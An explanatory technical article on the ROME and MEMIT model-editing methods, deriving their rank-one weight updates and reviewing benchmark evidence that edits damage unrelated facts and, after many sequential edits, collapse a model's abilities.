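# Collateral damage from model editing: ROME, MEMIT and the geometry of stored knowledge

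## How ROME and MEMIT change a fact in a model's weights

Model editing changes a trained language model's answer about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model. This is useful because facts go out of date, models learn mistakes, and retraining a large model costs too much for a single correction. An editing method takes a request such as "the Space Needle is in Paris" and calculates a small change to a few of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The edited model should give the new answer about the Space Needle and its old answers about everything else. Researchers often insert false facts like this one so that they can attribute the new answer to the edit rather than to something the model already knew.

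*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes one fact at a time. Later that year, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands at once. Both methods are old by the standards of the field, but ROME remains a common point of comparison. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a paper on editing moral judgements, applies ROME to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

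ROME and MEMIT usually make the intended change, but they also cause collateral damage, meaning any change to facts or abilities that an edit should have left alone. ROME's central formula comes from *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), in which Bau, Liu and colleagues already sought to change one rule in an image generator "with minimal collateral damage".

### The MLP layer as a memory

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token has a vector, its hidden state, which passes up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) then works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, the MLP does this:

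k = σ(W_in h), then m = Wk

The first matrix, W_in, turns the hidden state h into a vector that is typically four times as long. The function σ sets negative entries to zero or close to it. The output matrix W brings the result back to the original length, and the layer adds this output, m, to the hidden state.

MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that these layers work as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). In their reading, each hidden unit is one memory cell. Its weights in the first matrix detect a pattern in the text, and its weights in the second determine what it adds to the prediction when the pattern appears. The researchers sampled 160 units from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each unit most. The students found at least one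 recognisable pattern for every unit, such as phrases ending in a time range or sentences about television shows. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is a recent example of work that uses the same formula and reading.

But Geva and colleagues found that a typical input switches on between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 units at once. ROME therefore treats the whole activation vector k as the key, rather than each unit separately, the whole output as the value v, and the matrix W as the memory that links them, so that Wk = v. "Key" and "value" have these meanings from here on.

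Bau and colleagues use simple algebra to show how a matrix W can store pairs of keys and values. Suppose the keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and let W be the sum of the products v_i k_iᵀ, one for each pair. Multiplying W by a key then returns exactly that key's value, because every other term contains the dot product of two perpendicular keys, which is zero. Keys with N entries allow up to N such pairs. With more pairs, or with keys at other angles, W can generally only approximate the values, and the usual choice is the matrix that minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖², where K and V hold the keys and values as columns. ROME and MEMIT assume that ordinary training has left W at such an optimum, which is an idealisation because W wasn't trained with that goal.

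### Which layer to edit

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit using an experiment called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose right continuation is "Seattle". The first run was normal, and they recorded every hidden state. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47% over 1,000 known facts. The third run kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first. If the right answer recovers, the information it needs must pass through that state. Recovery was strong just before the prediction, as expected, but also at the last token of the subject, in the middle of the model's 48 layers. Restoring the single state at that token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost. Restoring the outputs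 of ten neighbouring MLP layers there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for ten attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its full name, and they placed ROME's edit at layer 18. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines whether a strong tracing effect marks the best layer to edit.

### ROME step by step

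Take the request to move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris.

ROME first finds the key by running the model on text ending in "Space Needle" and reading the MLP's hidden activations at the last token. These activations vary with the preceding text, so ROME puts different random openings before the name and averages the results. The paper gives 50 openings in its main text and 20 in an appendix. Without any openings, the overall score falls from 89.2 to 86.1. The released code did not use this averaged key everywhere the formula requires it, which later turned out to matter.

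ROME next finds the new value by replacing the MLP's output at "Needle" with a trial vector, which it adjusts by gradient descent for at most 20 steps until the model gives "Paris" a high probability. The model's weights stay fixed during this search. A second goal of the search is to keep the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. This is necessary because this type of transformer processes text from left to right, so the key at "Needle" is the same whatever question follows, and one value has to work for every question. Even so, an edit sometimes changes what the model generates about other aspects of the subject. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL produced text that linked the game to Microsoft Office.

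The last step writes the pair into W. ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that fits all the old pairs as well as possible while returning the new value exactly:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

Write C for KKᵀ, the sum of the products of each old key with itself. This is the key covariance (strictly, an uncentred one). The original matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ, the standard condition for a least-squares optimum. With the constraint added, the condition becomes ŴC = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ for some vector Λ. Subtracting the first from the second removes the old values altogether and leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so that

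Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Requiring Ŵk = v determines Λ. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

Since V has dropped out, ROME needs only C, not a list of the facts a layer holds. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys taken from Wikipedia text, using every token, not just names. C is large along directions that many keys share, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the edit along those directions and turns it towards directions that fewer keys share.

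The formula also gives the damage to any other fact. Let δ = v − Wk be the change in the edited fact's value. A fact with key k′ then moves by pδ, where

p = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This fraction p is the overlap coefficient of the two facts. The second fact does not change when p = 0 and receives the whole change when p = 1.

### A worked example

Suppose keys have only two entries and the memory holds two facts, with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Edit the first by δ.

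If the identity matrix replaces C, p is the dot product of the two keys divided by the first key's squared length, which is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6. The edit then changes the second fact's value by 0.6δ, more than half the change intended for the first.

When C is computed from the two keys, its rows are (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and the rows of its inverse are (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). So C⁻¹k = (1, −0.75). Its product with the first key is 1, as the edit requires. Its product with the second is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The edit direction is therefore orthogonal to the second key, and the second fact does not change, even though the two keys are as close together as before.

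That remedy stops working once a third fact with key (0, 1) is added. Any change that moves the first fact by exactly δ must act through a row of the form (1, b), which moves the second fact by (0.6 + 0.8b)δ and the third by bδ. Setting b = −0.75 leaves the second fact unchanged and b = 0 leaves the third unchanged, but no value of b does both. If C includes all three keys, ROME's formula gives b ≈ −0.29, which moves the second fact by about 0.37δ and the third by about −0.29δ. These shifts minimize the total squared disturbance to the two facts, but they can't both be zero because the three keys share only two dimensions.

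This kind of crowding is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using very small networks in which a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction. In three dimensions, three features can each have their own axis, so reading one never picks up another. Six features can share the same space if they point to the corners of an octahedron, with two pointing opposite ways along each axis. An active feature then registers as a negative amount of its opposite, but a function that sets negative numbers to zero can remove this error, provided the two seldom occur together. Large networks have much more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with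 the number of dimensions, and storing far more features may be worth a little interference. However, the networks in these experiments were trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

### MEMIT: many edits over several layers

ROME handles one fact at a time, and a user with a thousand corrections would have to run it a thousand times on the same model. MEMIT solves for the whole batch together. It stacks the new keys into a matrix K₁ and collects in R the gap between each new value and what the layer returns now. The change to the weights is

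Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average outer product of sampled old keys with themselves, multiplied by a number λ that sets the weight of the old memories. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference from ROME is that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT only keeps its squared error small. In the two-key example, if C₀ equals the C computed there, MEMIT moves the first fact by only half of δ, because the errors on the old and new values for that key have equal weight. The second fact again does not change.

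λ sets the trade-off between making the edit and preserving the model's other knowledge. Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Raising λ better preserved unrelated facts and fluency but weakened the edits, with the best balance near 10,000. The right setting depends on the model. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

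MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, on the reasoning that small changes to many matrices disturb a model less than a large change to one. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, where tracing gave MLP layers the largest role. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the change in the hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer, and caps its size at three-quarters of the original state's length. It then edits layer 3, which is meant to supply a sixth of that change. Because the new weights alter everything above them, MEMIT runs the model again before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing. It continues this way up to layer 8, which has to supply all that remains. In tests that edited fewer layers, the edits were less effective and did more harm to neighbouring facts.

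### How researchers score an edit

Three measures have become standard. Efficacy is the share of edits that work on their own prompt. Generalisation is the share that also work on paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, which the ROME and MEMIT papers call specificity, is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model still does well after the edit. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) formally defines an ideal edit as one after which the model gives the new answer on the edit prompt and every equivalent prompt, and matches the original model on all others. No test can cover all the other prompts, so a locality score depends heavily on which ones a dataset samples.

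The older of the two usual datasets is zsRE, which comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017). That paper turned the task of extracting facts from text into question answering. The edits in zsRE are true facts. One record contains a question about what year the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service (1958), along with a rephrased version. To test locality, it also includes an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) explains that the locality question is picked at random. The model gets a question right if its top choice is the expected answer.

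Meng and colleagues built the second dataset, CounterFact, for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records contains an edit that introduces a false fact. One edit moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Two paraphrases test generalisation, and ten neighbourhood prompts test locality by asking about other organisations that are headquartered in Ankara, such as the broadcaster TRT Haber. These are the facts an edit is most likely to change unintentionally, because their subjects probably have similar keys. The edit succeeds if the model now gives Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara for the university, and a neighbouring fact counts as preserved if Ankara is still the more probable answer of the two.

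The measured damage depends heavily on which neighbouring facts are tested. Plain fine-tuning of one layer lowers GPT-2 XL's locality score from 24.2 to 23.2 on zsRE, but from 78.1 to 40.4 on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues therefore judged zsRE's locality score a poor detector of damage.

### The scores of 2022

These are the original CounterFact results, in per cent. The single-edit rows come from the ROME paper and the 10,000-edit rows from the MEMIT paper. Both sets include the unedited model's scores on the same tests.

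| Model | Method | Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | none | 0 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | fine-tuning | 1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | none | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's results for a single edit were excellent for their time. It nearly always made the change, the change held under paraphrase, and locality fell by less than three points. The locality score misses some side effects, because it counts a neighbour as intact as long as the right answer stays more probable than the new one. The right answer's average lead shrank from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning,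 but somewhat less fluent, a difference in fluency that the automatic measure had missed.

ROME's performance deteriorates when it edits the same model many times. On GPT-J, its scores held up to about 10 edits and were slipping by 32. After 10,000, all three scores were about 50%, which is chance level on a test of which of two answers is more likely. MEMIT made the same 10,000 changes with efficacy close to 99%, a result that made large-scale editing look practical. Its neighbourhood score still fell by almost ten points, so on balance about one neighbourhood prompt in ten went from right to wrong. MEMIT also made these edits in a single large batch, which is its best case. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT edits to GPT-J one after another and found that the neighbourhood score declined continuously as the edits accumulated.

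## What goes wrong after an edit

Researchers found several kinds of damage in edited models when they tested them with questions beyond those behind the 2022 scores, which had made ROME's single edits look almost harmless. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the problems and divided them into changes to facts outside the edit, loss of general abilities, and failure to draw the consequences of the new fact. The last should be counted separately from collateral damage, because the model has changed too little rather than too much.

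### Similar subjects

CounterFact tests neighbouring subjects with prompts that never mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, suspected that this hides some of the damage. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. After text that mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and words such as "Vatican" became more likely.

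Their harder test, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt. For example, the model is given the statement that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English and must then complete a sentence about Montesquieu's native language. After single edits to GPT-J, ROME's neighbourhood score was 79% on the old prompts and 33% on the new ones, while MEMIT's fell from 82% to 40%. The unedited model's score also fell, from 83% to 63%, because the added sentence itself suggests a wrong answer, but the drop was more than twice as large for both edited models. Constrained fine-tuning of one layer, which scored no better than ROME on the old prompts, scored 54% on the new ones.

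The neighbourhood score also compares only two possible answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, instead compared a model's predictions before and after editing. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. The neighbourhood score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the most likely next token stayed the same on only 76.8% of the prompts. On zsRE, that token changed on more than half of the prompts, while the usual locality score rose from 38.5% to 43.4%. One reason is that Llama 3's original answers matched zsRE's answer key on only about a third of the questions, so the score had few correct answers to track. A changed token doesn't always mean a lost fact, since a model can word the same answer differently.

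### Other facts about the same subject

In ROME and MEMIT, all facts about one subject have nearly the same key. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user edits several facts about the same subject. CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, so they built a benchmark called S2RKE, with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 each. A typical pair of edits changes a basketball player's team and citizenship.

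Researchers ran sequences of edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a relative of MEMIT, on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, repeating each setting 30 times. In half of the settings, the first and last edits shared a subject, and the first edit scored much lower at the end of those sequences. A further test with MEMIT on GPT-J linked this drop to the keys. When two edits shared a subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

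The overlap coefficient predicts this result, because p is 1 when two keys are the same. Making both edits in one batch doesn't help, because MEMIT must fit one key to two different values, and the least-squares solution falls between them. Plain fine-tuning showed little of this interference, but its edits were also less effective, so there was less to disrupt.

S2RKE measures damage to earlier edits. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, looked at facts that nobody had edited. After a change to who is president of the United States, for example, the model should still know that the capital is Washington. Their benchmark, FINE-KED, asks for such facts, which share a subject with the edit but are logically independent of it. These are the results for LLaMA-3 8B, in per cent, next to the CounterFact neighbourhood score:

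| Method | Neighbouring subjects | Same subject, other facts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| ROME | 77.3 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT | 80.9 | 61.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.5 | 65.6 |

ROME lowered the model's score by about 9 points on neighbouring subjects and 28 on the edited subject. AlphaEdit uses null-space projection, which restricts the weight change to directions that a chosen set of preserved keys does not use. It still lowered the score on the edited subject by 15 points, probably because its preserved keys come from broad samples of text and do little to protect this particular subject. Zhang and colleagues' method, which tries to separate the edited attribute from the rest of the subject's representation, lowered that score by 10 points.

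FINE-KED also sorts its questions by how similar their relation is to the edited one. In LLaMA-3, ROME lowered scores by 34 points on questions with the most similar relations and by 24 points on those with the least similar. In GPT-2 XL, the losses were 16 and 14 points, so similarity made little difference.

### General abilities

Editing can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the edited facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B one fact at a time and tested them on world knowledge, arithmetic, reasoning and reading comprehension. Most methods did little harm within the first 20 edits. As the number of edits neared 100, scores fell rapidly with some methods, including ROME, but LLaMA-2's scores stayed largely intact after hundreds of edits with PMET. The researchers also made 10,000 sequential edits with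 ROME, MEMIT and PMET, and the resulting models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

In the Pythia family, which ranges from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, damage from ROME built up more slowly in larger models, but damage from MEMIT did not depend on model size. Instruction-tuned models also declined more slowly than their base versions.

Those thresholds date from 2024, but newer models and methods do not reliably avoid the damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports results for five pairings of a model with an editing method. After 1,000 sequential edits, three of the five scored at about chance level on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question. AlphaEdit on a Qwen model scored 27.5%, MEMIT on Mistral 24.25%, and an aggressive form of LoRA fine-tuning on Mistral 21.25%.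 MEMIT on Qwen still scored 60.5%, for no obvious reason. The MEMIT runs estimated the key covariance from fewer samples than the published setting, which may have worsened their results. Throughout the runs, every edit succeeded and neighbourhood locality looked normal.

MMLU can also miss damage. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), ROME lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU questions by only 1.17%, the largest loss of any method in the comparison. Questions written to test locality showed much clearer differences between the methods, so an evaluation needs both kinds of test.

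### Slow forgetting, then collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tracked how a model declined as edits accumulated. The researchers drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact edits, with no subject repeated within a set, and used ROME to apply the edits in each set one after another. At regular intervals they checked how many earlier edits the model had forgotten and how well it did four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

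As edits accumulated, GPT-J at first lost earlier ones slowly, and its task scores declined. Then a single further edit erased nearly all of them, and the model could no longer do the tasks or reliably take new edits. This collapse came after as few as 100 edits in some sets and as many as 1,000 in others. The edits that triggered it moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as ordinary edits did. They also ruined a previously unedited model, so accumulation alone cannot explain the collapse.

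MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. With one edit at a time, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits, and until then it forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits as it did under ROME. Its task scores held up, but GPT-2 XL could no longer recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. None of the MEMIT edits that triggered a collapse did the same harm when applied first, so the accumulation of edits is a better explanation here. The experimenters suggest that the edited layers drift so far from their original weights that the untouched layers can no longer use their output. The distance grew steadily and then jumped at the point of collapse, but that correlation doesn't establish the cause.

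### When other answers should change

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy but leave its height unchanged. The wanted spread of an edit, here from Rome to Italy, is called propagation. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call it a ripple effect in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Confusingly, *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, uses the same term for unwanted spread, such as harm to a model's knowledge of allergies after someone removes its knowledge of virology.

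The benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits and six tests. Take an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother. Four tests check for changes that should follow:

- The brother should now have Prince as a sibling.
- Questions about the professions of Prince's siblings should take the brother into account.
- So should questions about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
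- The edit should also work under the name Prince Roger Nelson.

The other two tests check that Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister and that his mother has not changed.

The tests counted only successful edits and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to calculate the weight change) averaged 38% to 66% accuracy across the tests, depending on the model. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits propagated worst for well-known subjects, where more related facts need to change. With ROME on GPT-J, logical consequences such as the first in the list were correct 53.8% of the time for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

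RippleEdits also shows severe collateral damage. On questions about the subject that the edit should not affect, all of which GPT-2 XL had answered correctly before, it scored 37.6% after ROME and 39.1% after MEMIT. This is far worse than ROME's neighbourhood score suggests, partly because the questions concern the edited subject and partly because the model has to produce the answer, not just rank it above one alternative.

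When a ROME edit fails to propagate to a related fact, the model usually doesn't return the old answer either. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 such failures on each of three models and found the original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model output a different wrong answer or stated that the answer was unknown.

### Edits without definite consequences

RippleEdits relies on hand-written rules about which facts depend on which. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that for many edits no such rule exists. For example, if a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine which. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own, but in many cases it isn't clear which world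 that is. What follows from a new fact also depends on the model's other beliefs, which editing tests seldom check.

An edit also comes without the context needed to interpret it. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome could mean that someone dismantled it and rebuilt it there, in which case it still stood in Paris for the 1889 World's Fair. It could also mean that the tower was always in Rome, in which case much of its history has to change.

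Hase and colleagues trained a small model of 83 million parameters on an artificial corpus about an invented world. In that world some facts make others more likely, as a person's place of education does for their occupation. The researchers used a Bayesian model of the same data to calculate the probability each answer should have after an edit. They made the edits by fine-tuning the MLP output matrices with rank-one changes and ran 5,000 test cases. The model learned every edit, and its accuracy on other subjects hardly changed. But when an edit should have changed a second fact about the same subject, the model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. This small model had not learned basic logic even before the edits, so larger ones may do better.

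This complicates any count of damage. If unchanged answers are scored as correct, a model gains marks for wrongly keeping a person's old occupation and loses them for rightly revising it. Such a score is reliable only for facts that the edit clearly should not change. Facts about other subjects usually qualify. Facts about the edited subject are the most exposed to damage and also the hardest to classify. Birthplace and citizenship, for example, are different relations, but one is evidence for the other. It makes sense to leave out the doubtful cases, or to score them against probabilities as Hase and colleagues do, and to report propagation separately. RippleEdits already excludes relations its rules mark as dependent on the edit, so this ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the loss it found on GPT-2 XL.

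### Storage or method

Researchers largely agree that edits do this damage but disagree about the cause. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes it mainly to correlations in the model's internal space, where facts can lie close together even if people see no connection between them. On this view, the damage comes from how the model stores facts, so a better editing formula can only partly prevent it.

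Other results suggest that the edit itself causes some of the damage. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting the less important entries of the weight change to zero preserved more of GPT-2 XL's abilities, although removing too many weakened the edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protected the directions in which the weight matrices act most strongly and largely preserved general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. Changes to the editing procedure should not help this much if storage alone set the limit.

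The damage to other facts about the same subject fits both explanations. ROME and MEMIT read the key at the end of the subject's name, and another method could read it elsewhere. But the model itself must use whatever it retrieves there for every question about the subject. Researchers still dispute whether a better-calculated edit could change one of those facts and spare the rest, or whether the facts share so much of the model that any edit will disturb some of the others.

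## The case that stored facts overlap

If the way a model stores facts limits editing, its keys should predict the damage before anyone makes an edit. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) make the strongest version of this case in *Knowledge in Superposition*. They argue that language models store facts in overlapping directions (superposition), that every edit therefore affects other facts, and that these effects add up until the model fails. They call superposition "the fundamental reason" why sequential editing breaks down, and conclude that only a model without it would allow lossless edits. Their algebra is sound, but it is much less certain that it explains the failures researchers observe.

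### Adding up many edits

ROME's formula gives the damage from one edit: a fact with key k′ moves by pδ. Hu and colleagues work out what happens after n edits to the same layer. Each edit adds a rank-one change to the weights that the previous edit left behind, so

Wₙ = W₀ + Σᵢ Λᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ, with Λᵢ = δᵢ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

Here kᵢ is the key of the i-th edited fact, and δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ is the gap between its new value and what the layer returned just before that edit. To see what has happened to another fact j, multiply both sides by its key kⱼ and subtract the original value W₀kⱼ. The result is the interference term, the total distance that fact j has moved:

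Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ, with p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

The sum covers all n edits for an unedited fact, but only the later edits for a fact edited at step j, because step j set its value exactly. The latest edit is therefore always intact, and the oldest edits have the most interference. GPT-J's slow loss of earlier edits under ROME is what we would expect from this formula.

The formula is exact at the layer ROME edits. The keys come from the layers below, which the edits don't change, so only the values move. The formula fits MEMIT less well because MEMIT changes several layers, and an edit to a lower layer alters the keys above it. But within a single layer, one MEMIT edit acts through the same direction C⁻¹k as ROME. The edit may achieve only part of δ, but every other fact still moves by p times the edited fact's change.

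### What the overlap coefficient measures

The coefficient p is easier to interpret after whitening. This operation multiplies every key by C^(−1/2), which shrinks the space along directions that many keys share and stretches it along directions that few use, until the keys' covariance is the identity matrix. Write k̃ for a whitened key. Then

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (k̃ᵢ · k̃ⱼ) / ‖k̃ᵢ‖²

So p is the dot product of the two whitened keys, divided by the squared length of the edited one. It is zero exactly when the whitened keys are perpendicular. Every useful edit has a nonzero δ, so a fact is guaranteed to stay unchanged under any set of edits only if p is zero for each of them. Contributions from different edits could otherwise cancel, but only by chance.

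The earlier example shows what whitening achieves. The keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) start about 53° apart, and whitening with their own covariance moves them to exactly 90°. With the third key, (0, 1), whitening puts the first two keys 62° apart and the last two 47° apart. That is wider than before in both cases, but still not 90°. These are the values of p for every possible edit:

| Edited key | Effect on (1, 0) | Effect on (0.6, 0.8) | Effect on (0, 1) |
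|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.37 | −0.29 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| (0, 1) | −0.35 | 0.59 | 1 |

The top row repeats the shifts found earlier. The table is asymmetric because p divides by the squared length of the edited key, and the second key is shorter after whitening. Editing the first fact moves the second by 0.37 of the intended change, while editing the second moves the first by 0.60. Editing a key with close neighbours on both sides causes the most collateral damage.

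The table also shows how the effects of edits accumulate. Suppose a user edits the first fact by δ₁ and then the second by δ₂. The third fact, which neither edit targeted, has moved by −0.29δ₁ + 0.80δ₂, and the first fact is now off from its intended value by 0.60δ₂.

The new answer does not affect p. Once a user has chosen which subject to edit, the model's keys and C determine how the change spreads, and the new answer affects only its size and direction. This is why Hu and colleagues trace the damage to storage rather than to a particular edit. But p also depends on the editing method, because ROME edits along the direction C⁻¹k. Another linear edit could protect some facts better, but only by disturbing others more, since ROME's edit already minimises the total squared disturbance to the sampled keys.

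### Overlap in eleven models

Hu and colleagues then measured p in real models. They randomly picked 128 CounterFact records from those that all the models completed correctly, and read each key at the last token of the subject, such as "Darrieux" in "Danielle Darrieux". They estimated C from Wikipedia text and calculated p for every pair of facts in every layer. The eleven models were three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of Llama 2, and GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. To check that 128 facts were enough, they repeated the calculation with smaller samples and found that the distribution stopped changing shape before the sample reached 128.

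Every layer of every model showed some overlap. The values of p averaged about zero and most were close to it, but the distribution had heavy tails, so a few pairs overlapped far more than they would in a bell curve. In the last layer of the two Llama 3 models, the angles between whitened keys clustered around 90°, but the angles between the original keys did not. By contrast, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that keys of different subjects in a Qwen model were almost perpendicular even without whitening.

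Overlap appeared weaker in larger models of the same family and stronger in later layers. Hu and colleagues suggest that early layers handle features of syntax, which are often active, while later layers handle features of meaning, which are rarely active and so can share directions with less interference. The Llama 2 models appeared to have more overlap than smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models, so size isn't the only influence.

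These comparisons use kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Hu and colleagues take higher kurtosis to mean less overlap, but doubling every value of p would leave kurtosis unchanged, so it doesn't measure the amount of overlap. Their lists of the 20 largest values in the first layer are more direct evidence for the effect of model size. The twentieth-largest value is 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.35 in GPT-2 Large.

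If overlap causes the damage, larger models should show less of it. The Pythia results described earlier fit this prediction for ROME but not for MEMIT.

### Mayakovsky and Bukovsky

The most striking pair in the data is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian. Hu and colleagues report an overlap above 0.95 between the two in the first layer of four models, though their detailed lists range from 0.87, for an edit to Bukovsky in GPT-2 Small, to 1.00 in GPT-J. They conclude that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would also change Bukovsky's. The algebra supports this, because one matrix can't return two different values for the same key. Hu and colleagues don't report making the edit, so this remains a prediction.

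They attribute such high values to related knowledge, but the lists point to spelling. In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs of facts have a p of 1.00, and the next value is only 0.13. One of the seven consists of two statements about the University of Washington. The others are:

- Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky
- Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud
- Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov and Nikolay Nekrasov
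- Afghanistan and the Kingdom of Afghanistan
- Croatia and the Independent State of Croatia
- Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1

In every pair, the two names end in the same letters or digits. The key comes from the last token, which is often only part of a word. *SUIT* (2025), a paper on a later editing method, gives the example of "rome" in "Chrome". GPT-J also runs the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the current token. Two names with the same last token must therefore have the same key in that layer, whatever they refer to. This would explain why the values are exactly 1.00 and why they drop so sharply afterwards. The next pairs on the list also fit: Windows 2000 with the Honda S2000, a sports car, and the video game Final Fantasy X with the Honda CBX, a motorcycle.

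The first layer is therefore a poor guide to the damage from real edits, because MEMIT edits later layers of GPT-J, after attention has brought in the rest of the name. Names that share an ending may still have similar keys in those layers, but the published lists cover only the first layer.

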